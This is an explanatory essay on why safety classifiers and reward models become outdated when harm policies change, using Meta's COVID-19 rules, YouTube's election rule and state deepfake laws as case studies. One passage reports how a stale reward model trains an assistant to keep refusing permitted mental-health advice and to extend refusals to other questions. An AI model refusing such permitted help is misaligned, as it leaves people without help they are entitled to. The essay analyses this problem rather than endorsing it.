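# Keeping reward models and safety classifiers current when standards of harm change

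## What a frozen safety model keeps when the rules change

Social networks and the companies behind AI assistants handle far more text and images than people can read, so they use trained models to judge much of it for harm. A safety classifier, which many sources call a guardrail or guard model, labels a post or an assistant's answer as violating or not violating. A reward model scores an assistant's answers, and developers use the scores to train the assistant towards higher-scoring answers. Both kinds of model learn from examples that people labelled under a particular harm standard, the rule in force at a given time for deciding whether something is harmful. Developers usually freeze these models after training, which means they leave the weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, unchanged.

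Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, a survey written at Facebook, note that platforms revise their policies as public discussion changes and as people find new ways to abuse a network. Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, add two causes, regulation and companies' own changes of persona. When a platform issues a new version of its policy, the dated text that sets out the harm standard, some posts deserve a different label from that day on, but a frozen model keeps giving them the old one.

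### How a rule gets into the weights

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers train a traditional safety classifier on thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, curated under a policy fixed beforehand. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

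In the usual form of this training, the classifier gives each item x a score s between 0 and 1, and the label y is 1 if the annotator marked the item as violating and 0 if not. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]. A violating post with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and the same post with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Because the policy does not appear in the formula, it affects the weights only through the annotators, who read it and chose the values of y.

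A rule is hard to locate in a classifier after training. In 2020 Facebook barred users from selling firearms but let gun retailers advertise what their shops had in stock. A classifier trained on such decisions learns whatever wording or imagery separates permitted adverts from prohibited ones. If the platform later withdraws the exception for retailers, an editor can delete one line from the policy, but the classifier's weights contain no corresponding line to delete.

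A reward model learns from comparisons. Annotators see a prompt x and two answers, a and b, and choose the better one. Developers then fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which makes the probability that a beats b depend on the gap between their scores:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When the annotator prefers answer a to answer b, the loss for that comparison is −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where the σ term is the probability the model assigns to that preference. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If a scores two points higher than b, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If a scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises a's score relative to b's. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.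 A reward model therefore represents its harm standard as an ordering of answers, with no built-in line between harmful and acceptable.

One changed rule can put all the comparisons for a prompt in doubt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, used rankings of four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare.

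Annotators also add preferences to the data that no policy specified. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an OpenAI experiment in which annotators ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which was useless to people elsewhere. Mu and colleagues warn that safety data "can become outdated as safety guidelines evolve", and that repairing it often means paying for new labels.

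### The label depends on the date

Write p_t for the policy in force at time t, and g for the judgement of a careful expert who applies it. The correct label for an item x is then

y = g(x, p_t)

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, sets the problem up in much the same way, with a policy state p_t and a time index on every label. A classifier trained at time 0 receives only x, and training brings its output f(x) close to g(x, p_0). If the model is then frozen, it still approximates g(x, p_0) at any later time t, when the correct answer has become g(x, p_t).

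Suppose a frozen classifier with two labels errs on 5% of items under the old policy, and the new policy flips the correct label for 20% of all items. If the old errors were evenly spread, the model still errs on 5% of the unflipped items, which is 4% of the total. On the flipped items, every answer that was right is now wrong, so the model errs on 95% of them, which adds another 19%. The error rate rises from 5% to 23%. With an old error rate e and a flipped share d, the new error rate is (1 − d)e + d(1 − e). A model that was more accurate under the old policy does worse on the flipped items because it follows that policy more closely.

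Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts touching on hostility between men and women, had expert moderators sort them into four risk levels, and then added exemptions to the policy. One exemption covers emotional posts without antagonism, such as one about the pain of missing someone. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. One of the methods they tested judges posts with the help of retrieved examples, which they deliberately left as they were under the original policy. For the mid-risk label, this method's precision (the share of posts it labeled mid-risk that were mid-risk) fell from 64.6% to 47.6%, and its recall (the share of mid-risk posts it labeled mid-risk) fell from 63.4% to 47.0%.

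A fine-tuned model in the same experiment fell from 77.2% to 65.1% in average precision and from 76.6% to 65.6% in average recall. It is a less clean test because Lu and colleagues had included policy information in its training context. Still, the model appears to have adapted very little. A model that was right 77% of the time and did not adapt at all would be right between 61% and 66% of the time after a fifth of the labels had changed. This is a rough estimate that treats average recall as accuracy and assumes evenly spread errors.

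A new policy can also change the list of possible labels. Lu and colleagues allow for this by giving the label set its own time index. If a platform adds a category of harm, a frozen classifier may have no output for it and has not been trained on examples that show where the category begins.

### Standard drift and content drift

A classifier can also fail when its rules haven't changed. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* gives an example of this and an example of failure after a rule change.

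The first concerns political advertising, whose definition Halevy and colleagues describe as often in flux. If a platform widens the definition, an advert for solar panels that used to count as commercial may now count as political. This is standard drift, where the correct label for the same content changes because the harm standard changed.

The second comes from the 2019 debate over migrants at the southern border of the United States, when hostile posts began to use the word "caravandals". The rule against hate speech already covered such posts, but the word was new to the enforcement systems. This is content drift, in which the wording, topics or kinds of content reaching the model change while the standard stays the same.

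*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) gives the usual statistical terms for these two kinds of drift. Standard drift is a form of real concept drift, in which the distribution of labels for a given input, P(y|x), changes while the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays fixed. Content drift is a form of virtual drift, in which P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not.

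A team that confuses real drift with virtual drift will choose the wrong repair. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) reports that methods for real drift often reset and retrain the classifier to make it forget the old concept, and warns against doing this under virtual drift, where earlier examples may still be valid and useful. The team facing "caravandals" should therefore keep its old hate-speech labels and add new ones, whereas the team with the solar-panel advert has old labels that are now wrong.

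Virtual drift can be detected from the inputs alone, for example when an unfamiliar word suddenly becomes common, but methods for detecting real drift typically need feedback on how well the classifier performs. On the day a platform redefines political advertising, the incoming adverts may look exactly like those of the day before. Unlike most organizations dealing with drift, the platform wrote the new rule and knows when it took effect, but it has no list of the items whose labels changed.

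Real events mix new content with changes in how reviewers are told to judge it. When bogus COVID-19 treatments began to circulate, Facebook already had a policy of removing content that could lead to imminent physical harm. It updated its guidance to make clear to reviewers that the policy applied. The principle stayed the same, but reviewers had a more explicit instruction, so labels from the weeks before and after the update might well disagree.

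A label can also change because a fact changes. For example, a marketplace might ban adverts for recalled products. If a manufacturer recalls a child's car seat, an existing advert for that seat would then break the rule, even though neither the advert nor the policy has changed. The notation therefore needs another term, w_t, for the relevant facts at time t, giving y = g(x, p_t, w_t). As in standard drift, a frozen classifier now needs to give a different output for the same input. But a fresh copy of the policy would not help, because the missing information is the recall notice.

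### Why a stale reward model does more damage

When a stale classifier wrongly removes a post, the damage is limited to that post, and a reviewer can restore it if the author appeals. The classifier will repeat the mistake on every similar post, and a large network may have many of them. Once engineers replace the classifier, new decisions follow the new rule.

A reward model acts earlier, while the assistant is still in training. The assistant writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the assistant's weights in proportion to

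Ψ · ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

Here π is the probability that the assistant gives this answer, and the gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. Ψ is a rating of the answer's quality, derived from the reward model's score. A positive Ψ makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. This cycle repeats over thousands or even millions of batches. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how much the scores can change the assistant, but it limits good and bad changes alike.

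In an example from Sen Sharma and colleagues, a user with severe anxiety asks what might help. Under the old standard, the assistant must avoid the topic of mental health, so it declines and refers the user to a professional. The new standard permits constructive advice, such as grounding exercises, along with information on where to get help in a crisis. A reward model trained on comparisons made under the old standard would still rank the refusal first, so every training prompt of this kind would push the assistant further towards refusing. The assistant can then start refusing questions that nobody scored.

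Replacing the reward model afterwards does not undo this, because the finished assistant no longer uses it. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) call the static reward model a "frozen proxy" for human values. They write that when a requirement changes, developers following the standard workflow collect new annotations, retrain the reward model and train the assistant against it again.

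The contrast has exceptions. Some developers also use a reward model after training, to pick the best of several candidate answers. A stale score then affects one choice at a time, much as a classifier's mistake would. Others train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation. This does not avoid the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that in both methods the training signal is fixed when the data are collected. A stale classifier can also do lasting harm if developers use it to prepare training data. Mu and colleagues use a moderation model to find the safety-related prompts on which they train an assistant, and an outdated model would select the wrong prompts.

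### The choice platforms faced in 2020

Facebook's engineers faced this problem with classifiers years before assistants became common. Halevy and colleagues describe a workflow in which classifiers inspect content as users upload it. The system may immediately remove anything that a classifier marks as violating with very high confidence, and it sends doubtful cases to trained reviewers. The reviewers' decisions supply the labels for training the classifiers.

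A policy change disrupts the whole loop and can require engineers to retrain several classifiers, which Halevy and colleagues call a challenge to do quickly in such complex systems. They saw three options, all bad. A platform could enforce the new policy slowly, enforce it quickly and make mistakes, or rely heavily on human reviewers until the models caught up. The limit of relying on reviewers became clear in 2020, when the pandemic suddenly reduced the number at work.

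One partial remedy they suggest is programmatic labelling, in which engineers write their knowledge of a subject as rules of thumb and a program uses them to produce rough labels in bulk. They propose it for new topics and vocabulary, where it can quickly supply noisy training data or find a better balance of examples for people to label. For a changed policy, it would work only as far as someone can write the new boundary as such rules, which is hard when an exception depends on context.

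### Where a standard can be stored

The 2020 dilemma was so difficult because the current standard existed only in the classifiers' weights and the reviewers' memories. Designers have since found other places to store it. Retraining from scratch means collecting a complete new set of labels and fitting a new model to them. How much a team can do without retraining from scratch depends on where its system stores the standard.

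An ordinary classifier or reward model stores the policy in its weights, so the team can update it by continuing training on a smaller set of examples labelled under the new policy. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, finds that this takes far fewer resources than starting again. The chief danger is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of what the model had learned. A rule change complicates the usual protections, because the team wants the model to forget the old rule. Rehearsal, for example, mixes old training examples with the new ones, and if the old examples keep their old labels, they will teach the model the withdrawn rule again.

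The threshold, the score above which a classifier flags content, is the easiest part to change. Lowering it makes enforcement stricter and raising it makes enforcement more lenient, without any training. But moving the threshold doesn't change how the classifier ranks items. If a frozen classifier gives one post a score of 0.9 and another 0.4, no threshold can enforce a new policy that allows the first and forbids the second. Moving the threshold helps when the new standard is a stricter or looser version of the old one, and setting a separate threshold for each category of harm makes the method slightly more flexible.

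A policy-conditioned classifier receives the current policy p_t as text with each item x, so its output is f(x, p_t) and an edit to the policy can take effect with the next item. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the labelling model in *CoPE* (2025) both work this way. *CoPE* observes that one policy may permit or even promote what another forbids. Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models. The weights still determine how well the model reads a policy, and it can misread a new clause.

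A precedent library stores labelled past cases, which a classifier retrieves and compares with new content. In the system of Lu and colleagues, each case has a label, a written rationale and its own similarity threshold, and the system labels a new post by a vote among the most similar cases. To apply a changed policy, moderators relabel the affected cases without changing any model, but they must first find those cases. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on how accurate, complete, balanced and up to date the library is.

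The trained assistant is the least accessible place where the old standard is stored. Sen Sharma and colleagues call the principles fixed in its weights a "digital fossil" of the values held at the time of training. They compare a full new annotation project to demolishing a skyscraper whenever the zoning code changes. The alternative is realignment, which trains the existing assistant further to move it from the old standard to the new. Realignment carries the same risk of unintentionally damaging other abilities.

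A working product usually has several of these stores at once, and updating one does not change the others. If a company rewrites the policy text for the classifier that checks its assistant's answers, the assistant may still refuse requests that the new text allows. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then passes that content to a larger model that reads the policy. If a new rule covers material that the small classifiers never learned to pick out, the larger model will not receive that material, even if its copy of the policy is up to date.

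## Health-misinformation rules that were reversed or withdrawn

A team that suspects a safety classifier is out of date first has to establish which rule changed, when, and who decided it. COVID-19 misinformation is a good case to study because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published dated notices of several changes, and an outside board later examined the whole policy.

### Meta's rules from 2020 to 2023

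Until January 2020, Meta removed misinformation only when a local partner with relevant expertise warned that a particular post could contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm. It then began removing entire categories of false claims worldwide, according to *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies* by Clegg (2022), the company's president of global affairs. By April 2020, Meta had removed hundreds of thousands of posts, including some that claimed drinking bleach cures COVID-19 (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). Meta kept adding to that notice as its rules changed.

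In December 2020 Meta started removing debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, it added more claims to the list of those it would remove, including that COVID-19 is man-made, that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine, and that vaccines cause autism. Meta already barred these claims in adverts, so until that day the same sentence could break the rules in an advert but not in an ordinary post. Enforcement began immediately but expanded over several weeks, so a post that stayed up in mid-February is weak evidence that the new rule allowed it.

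On 26 May 2021 Meta stopped removing the claim that COVID-19 is man-made, 107 days after banning it in ordinary posts. Rosen cites continuing investigations into the origin of the virus and consultation with public health experts.

In July 2022 Meta asked the Oversight Board whether it should keep removing COVID-19 misinformation. Meta set up the Board to make binding decisions on individual posts and give non-binding advice on policy. By then Meta's list of claims to remove had about 80 entries. The Board's April 2023 opinion, *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, reports that Meta removed 27 million pieces of content under these rules between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal. That is just under 5%, but it is not an error rate, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity.

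The correct labels for some posts changed only after the WHO ended the global COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023. Neither the request nor the opinion had changed any. In June, Meta announced that its COVID-19 misinformation rules would continue to apply only in countries that still had an emergency declaration.

The public record of the 80 claims is incomplete. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had added, amended and dropped claims between March 2020 and October 2022, including one about the mortality rate of COVID-19. But the help page that listed the claims had no change log, and the Board found changes to it difficult to track. The Board recommended adding a log, which Meta agreed to do only in part. A platform can avoid this problem for its own engineers by saving a dated copy of every version of such a list.

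Secondary accounts are not a reliable source for those dates. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in a comment to the Board that the ban on "man-made" claims had lasted nearly a year and a half, but according to Meta's own notices it lasted three and a half months. The longer figure roughly matches the age of the whole COVID-19 policy at that point. Anyone who used it to reconstruct old labels would mark posts from 2020 as violations of a rule that did not yet exist.

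Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation rules in November 2022, while the WHO emergency was still in force and Meta was still removing posts. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reports that YouTube ended its separate COVID-19 rules in 2024 and now handles such claims under a broader policy on medical misinformation. Because platforms changed their rules at different times, a team that combines training data from several of them needs to know which platform each label came from and when it was applied.

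### What a frozen classifier gets wrong after each change

The table shows how a classifier would fail if its developers had frozen it just before each change.

| Date | Change | Kind of change | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Meta adds claims about COVID-19 vaccines | Claims added | Misses the newly banned claims |
| 8 February 2021 | Meta adds further claims, including "man-made" | Claims added | Misses the newly banned claims |
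| 26 May 2021 | Meta drops the "man-made" claim | Claim reversed | Keeps flagging posts that make this claim |
| November 2022 | Twitter stops enforcing its rules | Rule abandoned | Keeps flagging everything the rules covered |
| June 2023 | Meta ends worldwide removal | Rule expired with the emergency | Keeps flagging about 80 claims in countries without an emergency |
| 2024 | YouTube moves COVID-19 claims to its medical policy | Rule folded into a broader one | Keeps flagging discussion of treatments that YouTube now allows |

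A classifier's age doesn't reliably show whether it is out of date. One frozen in January 2021 would have missed posts claiming COVID-19 was man-made once the rule against them took effect on 8 February, but it would have matched the policy again when the rule was withdrawn on 26 May. One frozen in March 2021 would have matched the policy until 26 May and wrongly flagged those posts ever since.

Training on data from the whole period does not solve this. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 posts claiming that the virus is man-made. Reviewers labelled 700 of them as violating while the ban was in force and 300 as acceptable afterwards. If the classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, its average loss on them is

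−[0.7 log s + 0.3 log(1 − s)]

which is lowest at s = 0.7. The classifier learns to give every such post a score of about 0.7, which describes the mixture of labels and matches neither rule. With a threshold of 0.5, it would remove them all. Adding more data from the same months would not help, but relabelling the 700 posts, or leaving them out, would.

A reversal can also be hard to detect from a classifier's overall accuracy. If a test set held 100 posts for each of 80 banned claims, lifting the ban on one claim would lower a previously perfect classifier's accuracy by only 1.25 percentage points, even though the classifier would now be wrong about all 100 posts on that claim.

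Expiry affects far more labels, but it does not make everything the rule covered acceptable. Meta's policy on harmful health misinformation had separate parts for vaccines, public health emergencies and harmful miracle cures, and only the part on emergencies depended on an emergency declaration. In its reply to the Board, *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, Meta gives the example of black salve, a supposed cancer cure, and says it removes such a claim whether it concerns COVID-19 or any other disease. A post recommending bleach as a cure for COVID-19 would presumably still break the miracle-cure rule. A team that switched off its COVID-19 classifier in June 2023 might lose the only model that had learned to catch such posts.

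The June 2023 rule also made the correct label depend on the country, and a post's text was no longer enough to decide it. Meta said it could not moderate country by country at scale, so it stopped trying to find violations automatically and enforced the remaining rules only when someone alerted it to a violating post in a country with an emergency.

When a platform merges a rule into a broader one, someone has to compare the two policies clause by clause to find out which labels have changed, because the category names are little help. Some posts that broke YouTube's COVID-19 rules are now acceptable. Others may still break its medical rules, in which case only the name of the violation has changed.

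### Rules tied to a health authority

Meta's policy was to remove a claim during a public health emergency when health authorities concluded that it was false and "likely to directly contribute to the risk of imminent physical harm". Meta listed these claims on a separate help page.

The rule can be written with three values that are each either 0 or 1. Let E_t be 1 if there is an emergency at time t. For a claim c, let F_t(c) be 1 if the authorities consider it false, and let H_t(c) be 1 if they consider it likely to contribute to imminent harm. Leaving exceptions aside, a post that makes claim c breaks the rule when

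E_t × F_t(c) × H_t(c) = 1

In May 2021 Meta stopped treating F as 1 for the claim that the virus is man-made, which made the product 0 for that claim alone. In May 2023 the WHO's decision changed E to 0 in most places, which made the product 0 for all 80 claims at once. Neither event required a new sentence in the policy, so a policy-conditioned classifier given only that paragraph would have had the same instructions before and after. To update its answers, it would also have needed the current list of claims and the status of the emergency.

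If a reviewer records only "remove", the label stores just the formula's product, which becomes useless when one of the three values changes. If the reviewer also records which claim the post makes, engineers can keep the values in a separate table and look up the result. A reversal would then mean editing one row. Newly banned claims would still need new examples, and so would the exceptions, because the claim alone doesn't show whether an exception applies. Meta allowed people to joke, to ask "Do vaccines cause autism?" and to describe the experience of a specific, named person, provided the post made no categorical claim.

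The Oversight Board saw samples of Meta's correspondence with one health authority, in which Meta asked whether claims spreading on its platforms were false and could cause harm. When Meta asked about the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, the authority replied that there was no evidence for it and that unfounded fear could lead people to refuse the vaccine. But the authority also noted reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in male adolescents and young adults. A classifier built on that reply has to remove the claim about heart attacks and leave up an accurate post about myocarditis, although the two may share most of their vocabulary.

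After an authority's view enters the list of claims, it still has to reach the reviewers' guidance, then the labels, and then the classifier's weights. By the time of the Board's opinion, Meta had classifiers for this policy in 19 languages, while its reviewers worked from guidance in English. Meta told the Board that it had no information suggesting that the 80 claims no longer met the test, but it had not gone back to the health authorities to ask. The list could therefore have become outdated before any classifier did.

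The Board recommended that "false" should mean false on the best evidence available when the policy was last re-evaluated, and Meta accepted this in full. Under that definition, a classifier that follows the current list is correct even if an authority has since changed its position. The error is then in the list, which needs to be re-evaluated before anything is retrained.

The definition does not cover cases where authorities disagree. Meta relied on the WHO to decide whether there was an emergency, and turned to local authorities only if no WHO assessment was available. It relied on bodies such as the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to decide whether a claim was false, but the policy's text did not rank them. In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines to state that studies had not ruled out a link, and the following month the WHO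 restated that the evidence shows no link. "Vaccines cause autism" had been on Meta's list since February 2021. Two careful experts could now correctly apply a rule that refers only to "public health authorities" and still label a post making that claim differently. The policy's owner has to name an authority, or an order of authorities, before anyone can measure whether a classifier is right.

### Who may change the standard

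The Oversight Board supported continued removal in April 2023, while the WHO emergency was still in force. Meta had all but ruled out different rules for different countries, so the Board had to judge a single rule for the whole world. It doubted that milder measures would be enough. Fact-checkers never reached the overwhelming majority of the posts in their queue, and Meta did not let them rate politicians' posts. Demotion, which moves a post lower in people's feeds, had an uncertain effect on accounts with many followers. Meta's own research found that neutral labels linking to official information had no detectable effect on how often people read or shared misinformation. The Board described its opinion as a compromise among members with different views.

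The Board also insisted that exceptional measures be temporary. It asked Meta to reassess each of the 80 claims at regular intervals, such as every three or six months, and to consult a wide range of people, including dissenting scientists. Meta declined because the recommendation assumed the emergency would continue, but the emergency had ended two weeks after the opinion appeared. The worldwide rule therefore lapsed without a claim-by-claim review.

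This distinction matters for anyone who reuses moderation decisions to train a reward model. In 2023, Meta stopped removing the claim that vaccines cause magnetism in most countries, although nobody had found it to be true. An answer that denies the claim should still score higher than one that repeats it. The May 2021 reversal, by contrast, reflected uncertainty about the facts. After that date, an answer that treated a man-made origin for COVID-19 as disproved should no longer have scored higher than one that described the question as open.

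The Cato Institute objected to Meta judging truth at all. Before the pandemic, Meta had left most factual disputes to outside fact-checkers to avoid becoming an "arbiter of truth". Cato argued that a list of banned claims ended this restraint, and that emergency measures tend to become permanent. Health authorities make mistakes, and Meta enforces those mistakes on a huge scale if it treats their advice as final. If Meta instead corrects them, as Cato believed it did in May 2021 after a *Wall Street Journal* report, it is judging truth itself.

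The choice is less stark than Cato suggests. Meta's May 2021 notice mentions consulting health experts, so it is not clear that the company overruled them. Tying the definition of "false" to a date also lets a platform follow an authority without treating it as infallible. Cato is right that Meta still has to use judgement, since someone there decides when to ask again and whom to ask. But fact-checking can spread errors too. In March 2020 Meta put warnings on about 40 million posts based on around 4,000 articles by fact-checkers, using software to find copies of debunked stories. One mistaken article could have affected thousands of posts.

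Another dispute concerns government influence. On 23 September 2025, a lawyer for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, wrote to the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives. The Washington Examiner's *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech* (2025) quotes his statement that senior Biden administration officials had "pressed the Company" about pandemic content that did not violate its policies. He called such pressure unacceptable, but wrote that Alphabet had continued to develop and enforce its policies independently. He also wrote that officials "created a political atmosphere that sought to influence the actions of platforms", as quoted in a letter from state attorneys general published by First Liberty (2026). According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, he described YouTube's reliance on health authorities as well-intentioned but wrote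 that it "should never come at the expense of public debate". The company also offered banned creators a chance to return to the platform.

Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed this account in his reply to YouTube's chief executive. Raskin (2025) wrote that the committee had interviewed 20 Alphabet employees and that none had testified to coercion or undue pressure. A senior trust and safety executive did not recall the company changing its vaccine policy because of pressure from the administration. Another employee confirmed that YouTube had added vaccine claims to its rules in October 2020, when Donald Trump was president.

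Both accounts call for some caution. Alphabet's lawyer was responding to subpoenas from a Republican-led committee, and within days the company settled a lawsuit that Trump had brought against YouTube. Raskin chose his excerpts, and in several of them the witness says only that they don't remember any pressure. Still, the accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In both, YouTube wrote its own rules, and the lawyer described pressure to remove particular content, while many of the employees' answers were about how YouTube made its policies.

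Pressure over individual videos could still affect a classifier. If an official's complaint leads a platform to remove a video that breaks no rule, and that decision enters the training data, the classifier learns a standard that appears in no policy. Neither account shows that this happened at YouTube. A record of who requested each removal would let engineers find and exclude such labels. The Board recommended that Meta publish figures on government requests under its health-emergency policy, and Meta replied that it would assess the idea but that such detail was not a priority.

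Supporters of removal pointed to countries where COVID-19 remained a danger. In February 2023, fewer than 20% of people in Iraq, and fewer than 5% in Haiti and Papua New Guinea, had completed a first course of vaccination. The WHO counted more than 170,000 COVID-19 deaths worldwide in eight weeks that winter. Experts told the Board that misinformation had dropped substantially after Meta began removing it and would rise again if the company stopped. Many of those the Board consulted thought Meta should err on the side of protecting lives while so many were at risk.

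There was little evidence about the effect of removal. Meta had no figures on how common COVID-19 misinformation was over the whole period, partly because its own definition kept changing. It did have data for three weeks of March 2022 in the United States, when posts about COVID-19 made up 1–2% of views of Facebook posts. About 0.1% of those COVID-19 views were of content that broke the misinformation and harm rules, which is one or two in every 100,000 of all Facebook post views. But Meta had been removing such posts for two years, so the figure could have been low because removal was working or because there was little to remove.

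The Board accepted that Meta could ban a claim on a single health authority's assessment when the danger was immediate and there was no time to consult widely. To keep the ban, Meta would then have to consult more widely as soon as it could and show that the claim was still false and likely to cause imminent harm.

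## Election-period rules and newly recognised harms

Some rules apply only around an election. A video that complied with such a rule in August can break it in October, even if nobody's view of its truth or harm has changed. Other changes come from harms that had no category when annotators labelled the training data, such as apps that undress people in photographs. A frozen classifier gets both wrong, but the two problems need very different fixes.

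### YouTube's rule on the 2020 election

On 9 December 2020 YouTube started removing videos that claimed widespread fraud or errors had changed the result of that year's US presidential election. It already removed such claims about earlier presidential elections, but it had allowed them about 2020 while officials were finalising the count. According to YouTube's *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election* (2020), it made the change then because the "safe harbor" deadline, by which states settle disputes over their results so that Congress will accept them, had been the previous day, and enough states had certified their results to determine a president-elect.

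The rule was not retroactive (Tubefilter, 2020) and covered only videos uploaded on 9 December or later. If one person uploaded a video on 8 December and another uploaded a copy the next day, the rule applied only to the copy. A classifier whose only input is the video gives both the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them.

YouTube withdrew the rule on 2 June 2023, after removing tens of thousands of videos. YouTube said in *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023) that removal curbed some misinformation but could also curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm. The company still called the claims false, but it stopped removing them for all past presidential elections, so the withdrawal went further than reversing the December 2020 change.

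Anyone who reuses YouTube's decisions as training labels therefore needs to know when the user uploaded each video and when the reviewer judged it. A video uploaded in 2021 broke the rule if a reviewer judged it in May 2023, but not if the reviewer judged it a month later.

After the June 2023 change, YouTube kept its other election rules, including those against misleading voters about when, where or how to vote and making false claims that could discourage voting. A video claiming that forged postal ballots decided the 2020 election could now stay up, but one telling people that their own postal ballots would not count could still break the rules. The two videos would share much of their vocabulary, so a team could not implement the change by raising the removal threshold for everything about election fraud.

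In December 2020 YouTube gave no end date for the rule, so its engineers could not have scheduled the change in advance the way they could for a rule with a fixed window.

### Deepfake laws with a calendar

Many US states have passed such rules for political deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present* counted 28 states with political deepfake laws in January 2026, and more than half of those laws applied only for a set number of days before an election. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, which includes maps from July 2026, counts 31 states and gives 90 days as the most common window.

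The table shows three of these laws and when each began to apply before the general election of 3 November 2026.

| State | Window | Start for the 2026 general election | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Within 30 days of an election | 4 October, counting from election day | In force |
| Montana | Within 60 days of an election | 4 September | In force, except against two plaintiffs |
| Minnesota | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting starts | The start of absentee voting | In force while court challenges continue |

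The Texas *Election Code* makes it an offence to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, if the person intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. Suppose a campaign publishes such a video of a candidate for the Texas legislature before the election on 3 November 2026. The offence applies if the video is published on 4 October, but not if it is published on 3 October, 31 days before the election. A model that receives only the file must give the same answer on both days, so it will be wrong on one of them.

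More training data would not help, for the same reason it would not help with the mixed labels on posts about a man-made virus. If similar videos arrived evenly through the year, about 30 in every 365 would break the Texas law, so the model would score every video at about 0.08 and miss every violation at a threshold of 0.5.

The model also needs the jurisdiction. On 20 September 2026, an unlabelled deepfake of a legislative candidate fell within Montana's pre-election window, but a similar video in a Texas race did not, because the Texas window opened two weeks later.

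Even when a model has both inputs, someone must decide how to count the days. On 19 September Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint against her Republican opponent, Dan Patrick. His campaign had published two videos with AI-generated images of her at a football game, wearing a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". According to FOX 4's *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick* (2026), she filed it 30 days before early voting began. The political scientist Mark Jones told the station that the videos fell inside the window if "election" includes early voting, but outside it if "election" means only election day. The two readings give different answers for every day from 19 September to 3 October.

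Patrick's spokesman called the videos obvious parody, which could put them outside the Texas definition because it covers only videos made with intent to deceive. It is also unclear whether the law applies to federal races, a question Jones raised in KERA News' *Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad* (2026). Until a court decides these points, a platform's policy owner has to choose a reading and record it. Otherwise two annotators could both follow the statute and still disagree.

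Even when the date and state are known, the correct label can depend on who is behind the advert, as it has in Montana since 16 September. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) describes a case over mailers that showed Montana candidates holding pride flags. Judge Susan Watters found that the state's law on AI in campaign adverts probably violates the constitutional right to free speech, partly because of its exceptions for satire and parody. Her order protects only the plaintiffs, a former legislator and his political committee, because the Supreme Court has limited wider orders of this kind. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports that the order clears the way for the adverts they had planned for the general election.

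Whether Minnesota's election deepfake law prohibits a video can depend on the text posted with it. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, published an AI-generated video of Kamala Harris with a parody label. Elon Musk shared it without the label, and a state legislator, Mary Franson, shared Musk's post. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the appeal court's reasoning. The court reasoned that Kohls' labelled version was not a deepfake under the statute, because no reasonable person would take it for real, but that the law arguably did prohibit Franson's unlabelled one. A classifier that judges the video without the text of the post can't distinguish the two versions.

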